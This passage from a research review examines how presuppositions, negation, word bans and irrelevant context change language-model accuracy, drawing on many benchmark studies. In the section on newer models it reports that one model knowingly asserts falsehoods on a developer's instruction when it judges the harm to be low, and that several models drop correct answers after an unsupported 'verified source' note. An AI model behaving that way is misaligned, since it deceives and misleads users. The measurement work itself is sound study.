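These experiments seem to contradict the survey by Watson and colleagues, where presupposition had an odds ratio of only 1.06. The main explanation is that the survey gives true and false presuppositions the same label, and nearly all the presuppositions in benchmarks are probably true. The survey therefore mostly compared questions that assume something true with questions that assume nothing. There is no obvious reason why assuming that Panama seceded in 1903 should make it harder for a model to name the country it seceded from.

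Averaging accuracy over true and false claims would hide much of the effect even if false assumptions were common. In the table of five strengths, accuracy on true claims generally rises as the wording becomes more assertive, while accuracy on false claims falls. For Qwen 3 8B, the writing demand lowered accuracy on false claims by 24.8 points and raised it on true claims by 24.0, so overall accuracy barely changed, from 68.2% to 67.3%.

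More generally, suppose that a share *f* of claims is false, and that assertive wording raises accuracy on true claims by *g* points and lowers it on false claims by *l* points. The average change is

(1 − *f*)*g* − *fl*

The change in average accuracy is zero when *f* = *g*/(*g* + *l*). For Gemini 2.5 Pro, moving from the neutral to the unequivocal wording gives *g* = 5.8 and *l* = 7.6, so the two effects cancel when 43% of the claims are false. If a quarter were false, as in CREPE, the unequivocal wording would raise average accuracy by about 2.5 points.

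That isn't a reason to write assertively, because the model agrees more often without getting better at telling true claims from false ones. Its agreement only confirms what a correct user already believed, and it makes a mistaken user less likely to learn of the error. The risk comes from wording that treats a false claim as settled, and presupposing something true does little or no harm.

The comparison with the survey is not exact, because agreeing that Panama seceded doesn't answer the question of which country it left. The survey's low odds ratio, 1.06, is probably explained more by the scarcity of false assumptions in benchmarks than by the canceling. False assumptions may be far more common in real questions. CREPE found them in a quarter of its questions, though that share may be too high for chatbot queries because it comes from a forum where people ask about things that puzzle them.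 Even so, the survey's ratio does not show that a false assumption in a question is harmless.

### The cost of correcting people

Neither German experiment would have penalized a model for disputing every presupposition, true or false. Sieker and colleagues used only false presuppositions, and Lachenmaier and colleagues collected answers to true ones but did not analyze them.

*Don't `Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) found that methods that improved answers to questions with false presuppositions consistently made answers to questions without them worse. This was mainly because the fact-checking step often rejected assumptions merely because it couldn't verify them. The paper tested the methods on four benchmarks, with several families of models and different ways of supplying retrieved documents. The medical questions came from Cancer-Myth, a 2025 set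 of patient questions about cancer.

With a realistic mix of questions, the methods lowered accuracy overall. For example, a hypothetical method that gained 10 points on questions with false assumptions and lost 4 on the rest would lose half a point overall if a quarter of the questions had false assumptions. But a patient who acts on a false belief about a treatment can come to much more harm than one who reads an unnecessary correction, so it would be more sensible to weigh errors by their consequences than to rely on average accuracy.

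### How far newer models have improved

Some recent models are much better at challenging a faulty premise. BullshitBench tests models with questions that use real technical terms in a premise that makes no sense. Three judging models sort each answer into clear pushback, partial recognition or accepted nonsense, according to Arena, a website that presents the results. The Stack's *Claude is much better at calling bull on nonsense prompts* reports that models from every developer accepted the nonsense at least half the time until the second half of 2025. Then Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, followed by Claude Opus, began to push back more than 70% of the time, well ahead of the GPT and Gemini models. However, spotting an incoherent premise is a different skill from spotting a plausible but false one.

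Anthropic's own false-premise test is closer to the German experiments. The model gets two questions about each premise, one direct ("Does X exist?") and one that assumes the premise is true ("How is X usually applied?"), and passes only if it rejects the premise both times. *Honesty & Hallucinations* gives pass rates of 56.7% for the small Claude Haiku 4.5, 76.0% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 80.0% for Claude Mythos Preview. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest, followed by Mythos 5, with both ahead of Mythos Preview. If the test stayed the same between the two cards, Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 each fail on fewer than one premise in five.

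Opus 4.8 came first even though Mythos 5 answers more factual questions correctly. Opus 4.8 is more inclined to abstain when it is unsure, so a readiness to doubt may matter as much as knowledge. But when users supplied wrong answers to science and math problems, Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview tied for first, ahead of all the Opus models. A model can check those answers by solving the problems, which probably favors the more capable models.

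There is less published evidence after June. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, from September, lists no separate false-premise test. It does report that Mythos 5.1 is less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. Mythos 5.1 follows a developer's instructions to assert something it knows to be false more often than those models do, if it judges the harm to be low.

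Attributing a falsehood to a source still leads many 2026 models to give false answers. Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, took trivia questions that eight models had answered correctly and added a note that a "verified source" gave a particular wrong answer. The note flipped 45% to 88% of the correct answers in seven models, including GPT-5.4 and Grok-4.20. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the exception. In the five open models, a hedged note flipped the fewest answers and the "verified" note the most, which resembles the pattern in the five-strength experiment.

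Giving weight to a source can be reasonable, since people often supply documents for the model to use. But the note contained no evidence beyond the word "verified", and the models had answered correctly without the note.

A user's claim to be an expert usually influenced the models less than the supposed source did, and the two effects seem to be partly separate inside them. When Kumar and Chopra suppressed the internal signal that accompanied source notes in Qwen3.5, agreement with the false source fell by 70 points, while agreement with the false expert fell by only 17. Training a model to contradict its users may therefore do little to help a user who writes that they have found credible sources, as in the fourth strength of the Sphinx query.

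## Experiments that add a negation

Adding a "not" made little difference to the German questions about politicians, but it matters more when the right answer depends on it. Experiments on this use three kinds of prompt, shown here with the bridge that opened in 1932:

- A negated question, such as "In which year did the bridge not open?", accepts any year except 1932.
- A negated statement, such as "The bridge did not open in 1932", comes with a request to agree or disagree, and the "not" reverses the right reply.
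- A prohibition, such as "When did the bridge open? Do not mention 1932", limits what the model may write but doesn't change the facts.

The reply "1932" is a false answer to the negated question. When given after the prohibition, the same reply breaks an instruction but is still true, so it isn't a hallucination.

Language models have had trouble with negation for years. *Making Language Models Robust Against Negation* (Rezaei and Blanco, 2025) describes a 2020 experiment in which BERT, an early model, completed both "A beagle is a type of" and "A beagle is not a type of" with "dog".

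### Asking what something is not

Yoon, Lim and colleagues (October 2026) showed in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* that much newer models still make this mistake. They took questions from six benchmarks, two each on facts, logical reasoning and images. A program added "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means", so that "What is the capital of India?" became "What is not the capital of India?" OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna screened the results and rejected about 17% of them, mostly because "never" had added a meaning about time. This left 105,048 pairs, and the researchers used about half of them for the final test.

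Each model answered the two versions of a question separately. If it got the original right, the researchers checked whether it gave the same answer to the negated version.

| Model | Original questions answered correctly | Same answer repeated after negation |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.3% | 71.1% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 32.6% | 60.9% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 32.4% | 54.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 41.9% | 52.6% |
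| GPT-5.6 Luna | 52.3% | 52.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 47.2% | 47.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 54.3% | 39.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 44.8% | 37.4% |

The figures for Llama and OLMo exclude the image questions. GPT-5.6 Luna changed its answer in 48% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 60%. When models changed their answer, the new one was nearly always of the right kind, such as another city. GPT-5.6 Luna also graded the answers, including its own, but on a sample of Gemma 3 12B's answers, it agreed with human graders 98% of the time on whether an answer was repeated.

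Models were more likely to repeat an answer they had been confident in, although the strength of this pattern varied among the six open models. One would expect the opposite from a person, since someone who is sure that Madrid is the capital of Spain should find it easy to avoid naming Madrid.

The models also tended to give one reply more than others to negated questions of each type. In 42 of the 44 combinations of model and benchmark compared, the model changed its answer less often when its original answer was already that reply.

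### How a model gets from Madrid to Paris

Yoon and colleagues then looked inside four of the open models, mainly Gemma 3 12B. They studied attention heads, which move information between the words of a prompt, and neurons, which can raise or lower the scores of possible answers. When Gemma successfully answers "What is not the capital of Spain?", roughly the following happens:

1. Information about the "not" first reaches the words "the capital of". From there it reaches the end of the prompt, where the model forms its answer.
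2. Heads that would normally use "Spain" to retrieve "Madrid" pay less attention to "Spain", so "Madrid" loses support.
3. Other heads pay more attention to "the capital of", which keeps the answer in the category of cities.
4. A small set of neurons promotes a favored city, such as "Paris".

The neurons promote similar candidates within a category even when the original answers differ, so the model doesn't choose "Paris" by checking that it differs from "Madrid". By contrast, in the accounts of human negation that the researchers cite, people think of Madrid first and use it to work out what to exclude.

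A simple inequality shows why confidence would matter. Let *m* be the lead that "Madrid" has over "Paris" without the "not", *s* the amount by which the "not" lowers "Madrid", and *b* the amount by which it raises "Paris". The model repeats "Madrid" when

*m* > *s* + *b*

With invented values of *s* = 5 and *b* = 2, the model switches to "Paris" if the lead was 6 but still answers "Madrid" if it was 9.

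After a negation is added, the model's retrieval of "Madrid" may not weaken enough. In one attention head, attention to words like "Spain" fell from 36% to 9% when the model changed its answer, but only from 38% to 17% when it repeated its original answer. If the model lost track of the category, it would give the wrong kind of answer, such as a country, but this is rare. Promoting a favorite answer causes an error when that answer is the one to avoid, as "Paris" would be for "What is not the capital of France?"

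To test whether these components cause the change, the researchers reset selected heads and neurons in Gemma 3 12B to their state without the "not". This restored the original answer in 56% of the cases where the model had avoided it. In cases where the model had repeated the original answer despite the "not", strengthening the effect of the "not" on similar components stopped the repetition 42% of the time. The components clearly affect the answer, but they only partly explain the failures, most of which remained. The researchers also found no sign that these heads supported the original answer more strongly in the failures, so the link with confidence is still only a correlation.

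Training can reduce the problem. Yoon and colleagues trained Gemma 3 12B on one benchmark to shift its preference further the more confident it had been in its original answer. The rate of changed answers rose from 58% to 97% on that benchmark and from 47% to 85% on five others, with almost no loss in general ability. Ordinary fine-tuning on example answers raised the rates about as much, but the model then gave the same answer to about 92% of the negated questions of each type in the training benchmark. A model can score well on this test without getting better at working out what to exclude.

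### Registering the "not" and still answering wrongly

In *How Language Models Process Negation* (May 2026), Zhou, Zhou and colleagues gave six open models 648 prompts such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a", and checked which of two words, such as "mammal" or "frog", each model scored higher. The models were right 92% to 97% of the time without the "not" and 45% to 58% of the time with it.

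The lower scores are close to chance, but far above what a model unaffected by the "not" would have scored. Such a model would have picked "frog" almost every time and been right in fewer than one case in ten. Adding the "not" shifted the model's preference toward the right word in 95% to 98% of the pairs, though often not far enough to change the answer.

Zhou and colleagues attribute errors on negated prompts to attention in the later layers, which promotes words that often occur together. As a result, a model can complete "An animal that cannot fly is a" with "bird". When they switched off attention from a chosen layer onward, accuracy on negated prompts rose to between 64% and 69%. These figures are probably a little high, because they chose the best layer for each model using the same prompts they used to measure accuracy. The finding supports Hu and colleagues' explanation of the Einstein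 example, in which a strong association outweighs the "not".

The two studies differ on how models process "not". Zhou and colleagues found signs that Llama 3.1 8B builds a representation of the negated phrase as a whole, such as "solid" for "not gas", in more than 80% of examples, and signs that it suppresses the negated word in just over 30%. Yoon and colleagues emphasize suppression and a stock alternative. The difference may come from the prompts, because "not gas" leaves only two obvious possibilities, compared with thousands for "not the capital of Spain".

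### "They should not rob the store"

Two audits of moral judgments, first posted in January 2026 and since revised, produced more alarming figures. Both used 14 dilemmas from seven fields, including medicine, finance and war. In one dilemma, a repairman can't afford surgery that might prevent his daughter's permanent disability, and he has just worked at a store that would be easy to rob. Models had to agree or disagree with a proposal, either "They should rob the store" or "They should not rob the store".

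*Syntactic Framing Fragility* (Elkins and Chun, 2026) tested 23 models and collected 39,975 decisions. *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (Elkins and Chun, 2026) tested 16 models, mostly the same ones, and collected about 27,000 decisions. The commercial models included GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2, and the open ones were small, such as Llama 3.2 1B. The table shows how often each group agreed with each proposal, calculated from the published rates.

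| Models | "Should" (23-model audit) | "Should not" (23-model audit) | "Should" (16-model audit) | "Should not" (16-model audit) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese commercial | 31% | 73% | 37% | 79% |
| US commercial | 25% | 60% | 25% | 66% |
| Small open | 29% | 20% | 24% | 23% |

A model that favors an action should agree with a proposal that says "should" and disagree with one that says "should not", and a model that opposes the action should do the reverse. In both cases, its agreement rates for the two wordings should add up to about 100%. The commercial groups came fairly close, but the small open models disagreed with most proposals of both kinds.

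Elkins and Chun count disagreement with a "should not" statement as endorsement of the action. By that count, the small open models endorsed the action 77% to 80% of the time when the prompt included "not", compared with 24% to 29% when it didn't.

Elkins and Chun's highest figures, 97% and 100%, come from another wording: "They should not save their daughter if it means they must rob the store." A model could reject that proposal because it would mean abandoning the daughter, without approving of robbery. Elkins and Chun acknowledge that this wording changes more than the negation and don't attribute its effect to negation alone.

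Each model's summary score is the gap between its highest and lowest endorsement rates across four wordings, including this one. The gap averaged 52 points in the 23-model audit. In the 16-model audit, Grok 4.1 had a gap of 47 points without reasoning and 20 with it. Gemini 3 Flash had a gap of 0 points in one audit and 18 in the other, so small differences between models mean little.

One of Elkins and Chun's examples shows consistent answers, although they conclude that the models ignored the "not". In a dilemma about a soldier ordered to fire on a building, the small open models endorsed firing 100% of the time under both "should" and "should not". Under the scoring Elkins and Chun used, this means the models agreed that the soldier should fire and disagreed that the soldier should not.

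### What does "disagree" apply to?

On average, the small open models agreed about equally often with both wordings, as they would if they ignored the "not". But that doesn't explain the results for the robbery dilemma, where US commercial models agreed with "should rob" 40% of the time and with "should not rob" only 2% of the time.

These models are unlikely to have been endorsing robbery, because they always agreed that the man should not save his daughter if it meant robbing the store. More likely, they were confused about what "disagree" applied to. In English, people who answer "no" to "He shouldn't rob the store" often mean "no, he shouldn't". A model may use "disagree" the same way, to object to the robbery instead of the proposal. The instructions made this mistake easier because they didn't define "agree" and asked for the decision before the reasoning.

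Elkins and Chun had two trained coders read 198 of the responses. Of these, 102 had been scored as endorsing the action, but 39 of the 102 did not endorse it, including 25 that opposed it. In 13% of all the responses, and 32% of those from small open models, the reasoning contradicted the decision.

This correction removes the apparent rise in endorsement. Averaged over the 16 models, the original scoring puts endorsement at about 28% for "should" and 42% for "should not". The estimates based on human coding are 34% and 26%, so endorsement was slightly lower for "should not". The human-coded estimates are rough because the coded sample is small and contains relatively few "should" prompts.

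A model that overlooked the "not" and a model that misapplied "disagree" would both answer "disagree" and then give reasons against robbery, so the coding doesn't distinguish the two mistakes. Replacing "agree" and "disagree" with "he should rob the store" and "he should not rob the store" would help tell them apart. Elkins and Chun point out that flattery is a less likely explanation, because a model that agreed with whatever the user proposed would have agreed with "should not".

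Whatever the cause, software that reads only the decision would record support for a robbery, even though the model's own reasoning is against it. A person who reads the whole reply could notice the contradiction.

### Forbidding a word

In *Semantic Gravity Wells*, Rana (2026) studied how one model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, responds to prohibitions. Rana gave the model 2,500 prompts with an obvious one-word answer, such as "Paris" for "The capital of France is", and told it not to use that word. The model answered each prompt 16 times.

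The ban failed more often when the word was a more natural answer. Rana measured this by *P*, the probability that the model would give the word without the ban. The model used the forbidden word in 5% of answers when *P* was below 0.2 and in 44% when it was at least 0.8. The fitted curve for the chance of a violation is

1 / (1 + exp(2.95 − 2.76*P*))

which gives 17% at *P* = 0.5 and 45% at *P* = 1.

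Naming a word in order to ban it can also make the model more likely to use it. The ban raised the word's probability in 27% of the prompts where it failed and in 13% of those where it worked. In another 40% of the failures, the ban lowered the probability noticeably, but not enough.

Bans sometimes backfire, but on average they helped when the word was likely to appear without them. Rana's figures imply that the ban lowered the word's probability by about 56 percentage points when *P* was at least 0.8. When *P* was below 0.2, the average effect was close to zero.

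The model paid more attention to the forbidden word than to "Do not" in 90% of the failures, but also in 93% of the successes, so this can't explain why the instruction backfired in some cases and not others. The difference appeared in the last six of the model's 28 layers, where the push toward the forbidden word was stronger in the failures. Zhou and colleagues also found that the wrong word gained support in later layers. They attribute this to attention, whereas Rana found that attention in the last layers pushed against the forbidden word.

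Rana suggests naming a category instead of the specific word, for example "Do not mention any cities" instead of "Do not say Paris". This might prevent cases where the name itself acts as a cue, but Rana has not tested it.

### Would anyone ask this?

Many of the test prompts are strange. Yoon and colleagues told GPT-5.6 Luna to check the questions for grammar, "not naturalness or pragmatic plausibility". "What is by no means the capital of India?" passes that check, but a user would be unlikely to send it. A person who received it might assume that the negation was a slip and answer "New Delhi". Some of the repeated answers could come from models also treating the negation as a slip, and a model with more confidence in the original answer might be more likely to do so. People checked the questions and graded a sample of the models' answers, but nobody measured how people would answer the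 same questions.

These questions also have too many right answers. Almost any city is a correct answer to "What is not the capital of Spain?" Real negated questions usually limit the possible answers, as in "Which of these plants is not safe for cats?" Text about such topics often pairs the same negated wording with the right answer, so the kind of association that misleads a model about Einstein would probably help it here.

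Rana's prompts read more naturally, but the ban leaves the model without a good reply. If the model must name the capital of France in one word without using "Paris", it can break the ban, give a false answer such as "Lyon", or avoid the question. With an ordinary request to explain something without using a technical term, the model can find another wording.

### The gap between the experiments and the survey

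The survey by Watson and colleagues reports an odds ratio of only 1.36 for negation and gives no causal estimate. It also doesn't list negation among the features that become more common from Safe to Risky queries. This seems hard to reconcile with models repeating a correct answer in 37% to 71% of cases after a "not" is added.

Part of the explanation is that the survey's label covers many harmless negations. Cho and colleagues, who use the same set of properties, define negation as the presence of words such as "not" or "never", and give the example "Is it not possible to do this?" Removing that "not" wouldn't change the answer. Benchmark questions also need one checkable answer, so few are likely to ask a question like "What is *not* the capital of Spain?", which has many.

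Yoon and colleagues' figures also cover only questions that the model first answered correctly. If all questions were counted, the negated ones could look easier than the originals, even though the model often fails to change a correct answer when "not" is added. This is because a model that wrongly believes Sydney is the capital of Australia would be right if it repeated "Sydney" when asked what is *not* the capital. GPT-5.6 Luna answered 52% of the original questions correctly and changed its answer on 48% of those, so it got about 25% of all the negated questions right this way. It could also be right on nearly all of the 48% of questions that it first got wrong, for a total of up to about 73%.

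The survey and the experiment are therefore compatible, but neither shows how often a "not" leads to a wrong answer in everyday use. Negation may matter more in everyday prompts than in benchmarks because it is more common. Rezaei and Blanco cite an estimate that about 25% of English sentences contain a negation, while only 4% of the survey's queries do. Questions may contain fewer negations than other sentences, but a real prompt can include several sentences of background and instructions, and any of them could contain a "not".

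## Experiments that add irrelevant detail

A prompt may include background that has nothing to do with the question. To measure how much this worsens a model's answers, researchers ask the same question with and without material that leaves the right answer unchanged. The material can be an aside in the user's message, an earlier chat about something else, or documents that a search system retrieves and adds to the prompt.

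Most experiments add irrelevant documents to the prompt, and their results apply only loosely to users who mention irrelevant details. A search system can add thousands of words, while a user's aside is usually a sentence or two. But people rarely mention things for no reason, so it is more reasonable to treat an aside as a hint than to treat a stray search result as one, and an aside could therefore do more harm per word.

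The early tests used school arithmetic. In 2023, Shi and colleagues found that adding an irrelevant sentence to a word problem lowered models' accuracy. A 2024 test, GSM-NoOp, added irrelevant remarks to problems, for example that a few of the fruits were smaller than average. Models have since improved so much at arithmetic that these results are mainly of historical interest.

### Messages from patients

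Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) came closest to testing the effect of a talkative user in *The Medium is the Message*. They took 61 synthetic cancer cases, each with a patient's question, and 147 posts from a medical forum on Reddit, and reworded each in nine ways without changing the medical facts. Some versions added "colorful" language, such as "wow" and "really", or hedges such as "kind of" and "maybe". Others swapped or removed the patient's gender, or made only surface changes, such as adding typos.

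GPT-4, two Llama 3 models and the medical model Palmyra-Med, all now old, answered the messages. The smaller Llama model then recorded whether each reply, including its own, contained advice to manage at home, to see a clinician, or to get a test or other resource. Because a model's advice varies from run to run, the researchers subtracted the variation from rerunning the original message. The table shows the remainder for advice on managing at home, in percentage points.

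| Rewording | Advice changed | Wrong switch to managing at home |
|---|---|---|
| Colorful language | 12.9 | 5.9 |
| Hedges | 9.8 | 2.3 |
| Typos | 7.0 | 1.8 |
| Extra exclamation marks | 6.8 | 3.1 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.1 |
| All lowercase | 6.0 | 4.6 |

In a wrong switch, the model first advised against managing at home, as the clinicians did, and then recommended it after the rewording. The second answer could be unsafe.

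Colorful language changed the advice most and added the most text, making the messages 10% to 15% longer. But writing everything in lowercase adds no detail and still led to 4.6 points of wrong switches, so much of the effect is probably a reaction to any change in the text. Overall accuracy stayed about the same, which means the rewordings must have corrected some errors while introducing others. The extra spaces led to about 7% more errors for female patients than for male patients.

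A language model, not patients, wrote the colorful and hesitant versions. If a real patient writes that something "really, really hurts", those words may be relevant, because a doctor could use them to judge how bad it is. But that would be a reason to recommend more care, and the models tended to recommend less.

Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *The MedPerturb Dataset*, tested whether people react to rewording as models do. They had 36 medical students judge original and reworded cases, and concluded that style changes affected the models more. They measured consistency with mutual information, which is how much knowing the decision on the original case helps predict the decision on the reworded one. This is a poor measure here. A model that never recommends managing at home is perfectly consistent but scores zero, because its second decision is predictable without knowing the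 first. The models in this test almost never recommended it, so their low scores don't show that they were less stable than the students.

### A harmless preamble

Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *HACK*, put short preambles in front of trivia questions. They tested three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and used only questions that a model had already answered correctly six times out of six. One set of preambles imitated different kinds of speaker, including a hesitant one who begins, "so, I was kinda wondering if, uh, maybe you could help me".

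With these preambles, the models wrongly answered 4% to 6% of the questions they "knew" on one test and 9% to 13% on another. Preambles that asked for accurate answers led to almost as many errors, at 4% to 5% and 8% to 12%. After one such request, Llama 3.1 8B changed its answer for Greenland's national animal from the polar bear, which is correct, to the Arctic fox.

The researchers changed more than the preamble. The prompt included three worked examples when they tested the models' knowledge, but only one when a preamble came first. The selection also let in some questions that the models couldn't answer reliably. A model with a 95% chance of answering correctly on each try will pass six tries in a row 0.95⁶, or about 74%, of the time, and it will later get some of those questions wrong whatever comes before them. These two factors could explain a good part of the errors, especially since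 very different preambles led to similar error rates. The exact wording did seem to affect which facts a model got wrong, because any two sets of preambles shared fewer than half of their errors.

### Unrelated chats and documents

In January 2026, Lee, Jo and colleagues tested longer distractions in *Lost in the Noise*, using 11 sets of tasks that covered questions about retrieved documents, reasoning, alignment and the use of tools. They added to each task a random document, an unrelated chat from a collection of real conversations, or a text written by a language model to resemble the question without helping to answer it. The table shows the average scores.

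| Model | Nothing added | Random document | Unrelated chat | Text resembling the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 77.8 | 70.8 | 62.5 | 48.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 72.4 | 54.1 | 59.4 | 47.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 72.0 | 61.1 | 54.9 | 50.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.6 | 65.2 | 56.9 | 45.6 |
| Qwen3-30B | 58.8 | 49.9 | 49.3 | 35.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 58.4 | 45.2 | 46.5 | 32.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 32.4 | 11.6 | 23.0 | 6.3 |

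The paper's headline result, a drop of up to 80%, is the fall from 32.4 to 6.3 in the last row. The size of the drop depends heavily on the type of average. Lee and colleagues use the harmonic mean, which a single very low score can pull down sharply, and this model's score on one set of tool-use tasks fell from 10.2 to 0.8. With an ordinary average, the drop would be about 45%. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, it would be 29% instead of 38%.

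The unrelated chats are the most relevant of the three for ordinary users, since many people raise new subjects in the same conversation. After an unrelated chat, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell from 84.4 to 72.0 on hard science questions, from 87.7 to 83.3 on competition math, and from 74.8 to 40.0 on a set of retail tasks that require tools. Newer models may be less affected, but starting a new conversation for a new subject takes little effort.

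In the paper's table, DeepSeek-R1's score on BBQ, a test of social bias, fell from 93.0 to 33.7 when the added text resembled the question, but stayed at 85 or above when the added text was random documents or chats. The paper nevertheless cites the fall to 33.7 as evidence that random text is enough to make models misbehave.

Lee and colleagues also report that, with distractors present, accuracy was lower when models reasoned for longer. The extra reasoning may not have caused the errors, because models usually reason for longer about harder problems. Giving the models tools such as search and a calculator raised their scores on clean questions but lowered them when there were distractors, perhaps because the models accepted whatever the tools returned.

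### Why resemblance matters

Every model in that experiment did worst when the added text resembled the question. The researchers removed distractors that helped with the answer, but text that resembles the question may also point toward a wrong answer, which would make it misleading and not just irrelevant.

In a medical experiment reported in *Shallow Robustness, Deep Vulnerabilities*, Manczak, Lin and colleagues (2025) let a model answer an exam question, then added a few accurate but misleading sentences that made the second most likely option look more plausible. GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 92.5% to 49.0%. Merely asking it to think again left its accuracy almost unchanged.

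*Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models*, from November 2026, tests the similarity of irrelevant material to the problem separately from its amount. Gupta, Liu and Zou surrounded a short problem with other complete problems and told five open models to answer only the one repeated at the end. In one math problem, Julia starts with 195 scones and gives some away. An unrelated distractor is about Gavin's catches in a ball game, while a similar one is about Julia's cookies.

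Making the distractors similar lowered accuracy on math from 87.8% to 79.7%. Accuracy fell much further, from 52.3% to 21.0%, when the task was to work out a hidden rule from examples, because each distractor showed a different rule. But on a third task, following a chain of made-up substances back to its start, accuracy rose from 93.8% to 97.8%. The question named the substance at the end of the chain, so the model could easily identify the chain it needed. Similar distractors therefore seem to do harm when they contain a rival answer or method, but little harm when the question makes clear which facts are relevant.

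The amount of irrelevant text also matters. In a more realistic test, the researchers gave models a passage from a legal contract, a question about it and a varying number of passages from other contracts. GPT-5's score, which measures overlap with the correct wording, was 68.5 with the right passage alone. It fell to 61.1 with four random passages added, 49.5 with 19 and 40.8 with 49. With 49 similar passages, it was 29.1. Claude Sonnet 4.5's score fell from 78.0 to 53.6 with 49 random passages and to 40.5 with 49 similar ones.

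Some of this loss may come from added passages that also answer the question, rather than from distraction. For example, if the question is which state's law governs the contract, a passage from another contract could contain a good answer. Gupta and colleagues describe removing such passages from the similar distractors, but they don't mention doing so for the random ones. Also, 49 contract passages add far more text than a few asides. With four extra problems in the prompt, accuracy on the short math problems fell by only about 2 points, and accuracy on the chains rose by 3.

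### How an unrelated sentence weakens the right answer

An added sentence can interfere with a model's answer even when it doesn't suggest a different one. In *The Intrusion Pathway* (November 2026), Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues studied how this happens inside five small open models. They measured how a sentence placed before "The capital of Germany is" changes the score a model gives to "Berlin" as the next word.

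| Text placed first | Change in the score of "Berlin" |
|---|---|
| "Germany's capital city is Berlin." | +4.8 |
| "The capital of France is Paris." | +1.8 |
| "Calculator." | −0.2 |
| "Computers are useful." | −1.1 |
| "Computers perform mathematical simulations efficiently." | −2.3 |
| "The capital of Germany is Munich." | −2.6 |

A word's probability is proportional to *e* raised to the power of its score. If no other score changed, a drop of 2.3 would cut the odds of "Berlin" against any other word to about a tenth (*e*⁻²·³ ≈ 0.1). The longer sentence about computers lowers the score of "Berlin" almost as much as the false one about Munich, but the false sentence is more dangerous because it also suggests a specific wrong answer. The sentence about Paris closely resembles the question but helps, apparently by indicating what kind of answer to give.

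The models still have their information about Germany. The researchers traced part of the problem to a few attention heads. Without the extra sentence, these heads attend mainly to the question and pass on support for "Berlin". When the sentence about computers comes first, some of their attention shifts to it, and they pass on less support for "Berlin" and more for words related to computers.

To test this, Kukreja and colleagues stopped about ten heads per model, roughly 1% of the total, from attending to the added text. This restored 57% of the lost accuracy on average across four tasks, and helpful context still worked about as well as before. None of the five models was trained to follow instructions, and one of them, GPT-2 XL, dates from 2019, so the effect may well be weaker in a modern chatbot.

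### Training models to ignore it

Developers can reduce the problem by including irrelevant material in training. Yandex's *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a technical report on an open model, describes a test in which the model answered factual questions with and without related documents that didn't contain the answer. The documents lowered its scores by 30% to 40%. After the developers added questions with irrelevant documents to the training data, the loss fell to 10%.

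The model had learned to rely too heavily on documents because its earlier training examples of this kind always contained the answer. The test also encouraged this habit by putting four worked examples before each question, all with documents that contained the answers. The result is good evidence that training can correct an overreliance on documents, but weaker evidence that it would help with a user's asides.

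Training can raise or lower a model's score, depending on the method. Lee and colleagues tried several methods on Qwen3-4B, whose average score with question-like distractors was 24.6 at first and 25.0 with better instructions. Training it to imitate example answers lowered the score to 16.7. Rewarding correct answers raised it to 31.5, and also rewarding the model for picking out the helpful information in its reasoning raised it to 33.4.

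### What to leave out and what to keep

The most harmful details are those that a model could mistake for part of the answer, such as a second date in a question about a date. Small talk probably does less damage, although it may still affect the answer. This fits the modest odds ratio of 1.28 for excessive details in the benchmark survey.

Details help when they change what a good answer is. *How User Framing Affects Medical AI Reliability*, an article on HealthManagement.org, reports for example that removing examination findings and test results from medical questions lowered accuracy most, while removing demographic details usually had less effect.

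Whether a sentence is relevant depends on the question. Suppose the paragraph about the town's bridge also gives a weight limit of three tons, and the user writes, "My van weighs four tons." That sentence doesn't affect the answer to "When was the bridge opened?", which is 1932. But if the user asks "Can I drive my van across the bridge?", the answer is no because the van is over the limit. Without the sentence, the model would have to guess the van's weight, and if it guessed too low, it could tell the user to drive onto a bridge that can't safely carry the van.

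A user who isn't sure whether a detail matters should therefore usually keep it. The experiment with chains of substances supports this. Adding nine complete but irrelevant chains barely changed accuracy (93.8% compared with 93.3%). Replacing one name in the relevant chain with "the latter" lowered accuracy from 91.3% to 54.4%, even though the models could still work out what the phrase referred to.

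Keeping each detail next to its question also helps. When Gupta and colleagues mixed together the sentences of ten math problems, accuracy fell from 89.5% to 55.1%, although the prompt still contained every fact the models needed. A user who wants to know when the bridge opened and whether the van can cross it can put the van's weight with the second question, or ask the two questions separately.

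## Query length

A user who keeps every detail that might matter will write longer queries, and the benchmark survey has opposite results on whether longer queries are riskier. Across all queries, Watson and colleagues found that longer ones were associated with fewer errors. The odds ratio was 0.81 for each step on a rescaled measure of length, where a step is probably one standard deviation. The rank correlation between length and risk was −0.27, as strong as the correlation between lack of specificity and risk but in the opposite direction. But among open questions, which come without a passage, the share of Risky queries rose with length.

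### What the measure counts

The two results are compatible if the survey's query lengths include any supplied passage, as they should under its definition. Length is measured in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and 100 tokens are about 75 English words.

The direction of the overall result suggests that the researchers counted the passage in the query length. SQuADv2 questions that come with a passage are often short. If they had counted only the question, these safe queries would have been among the shortest in the survey, and longer queries would probably have looked riskier overall.

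The table shows with invented numbers how combining the two kinds of query can reverse a trend.

| | Short | Long |
|---|---|---|
| Open questions | 120 of 300 Risky (40%) | 60 of 100 Risky (60%) |
| Questions with a passage | 8 of 100 Risky (8%) | 24 of 300 Risky (8%) |
| All | 128 of 400 Risky (32%) | 84 of 400 Risky (21%) |

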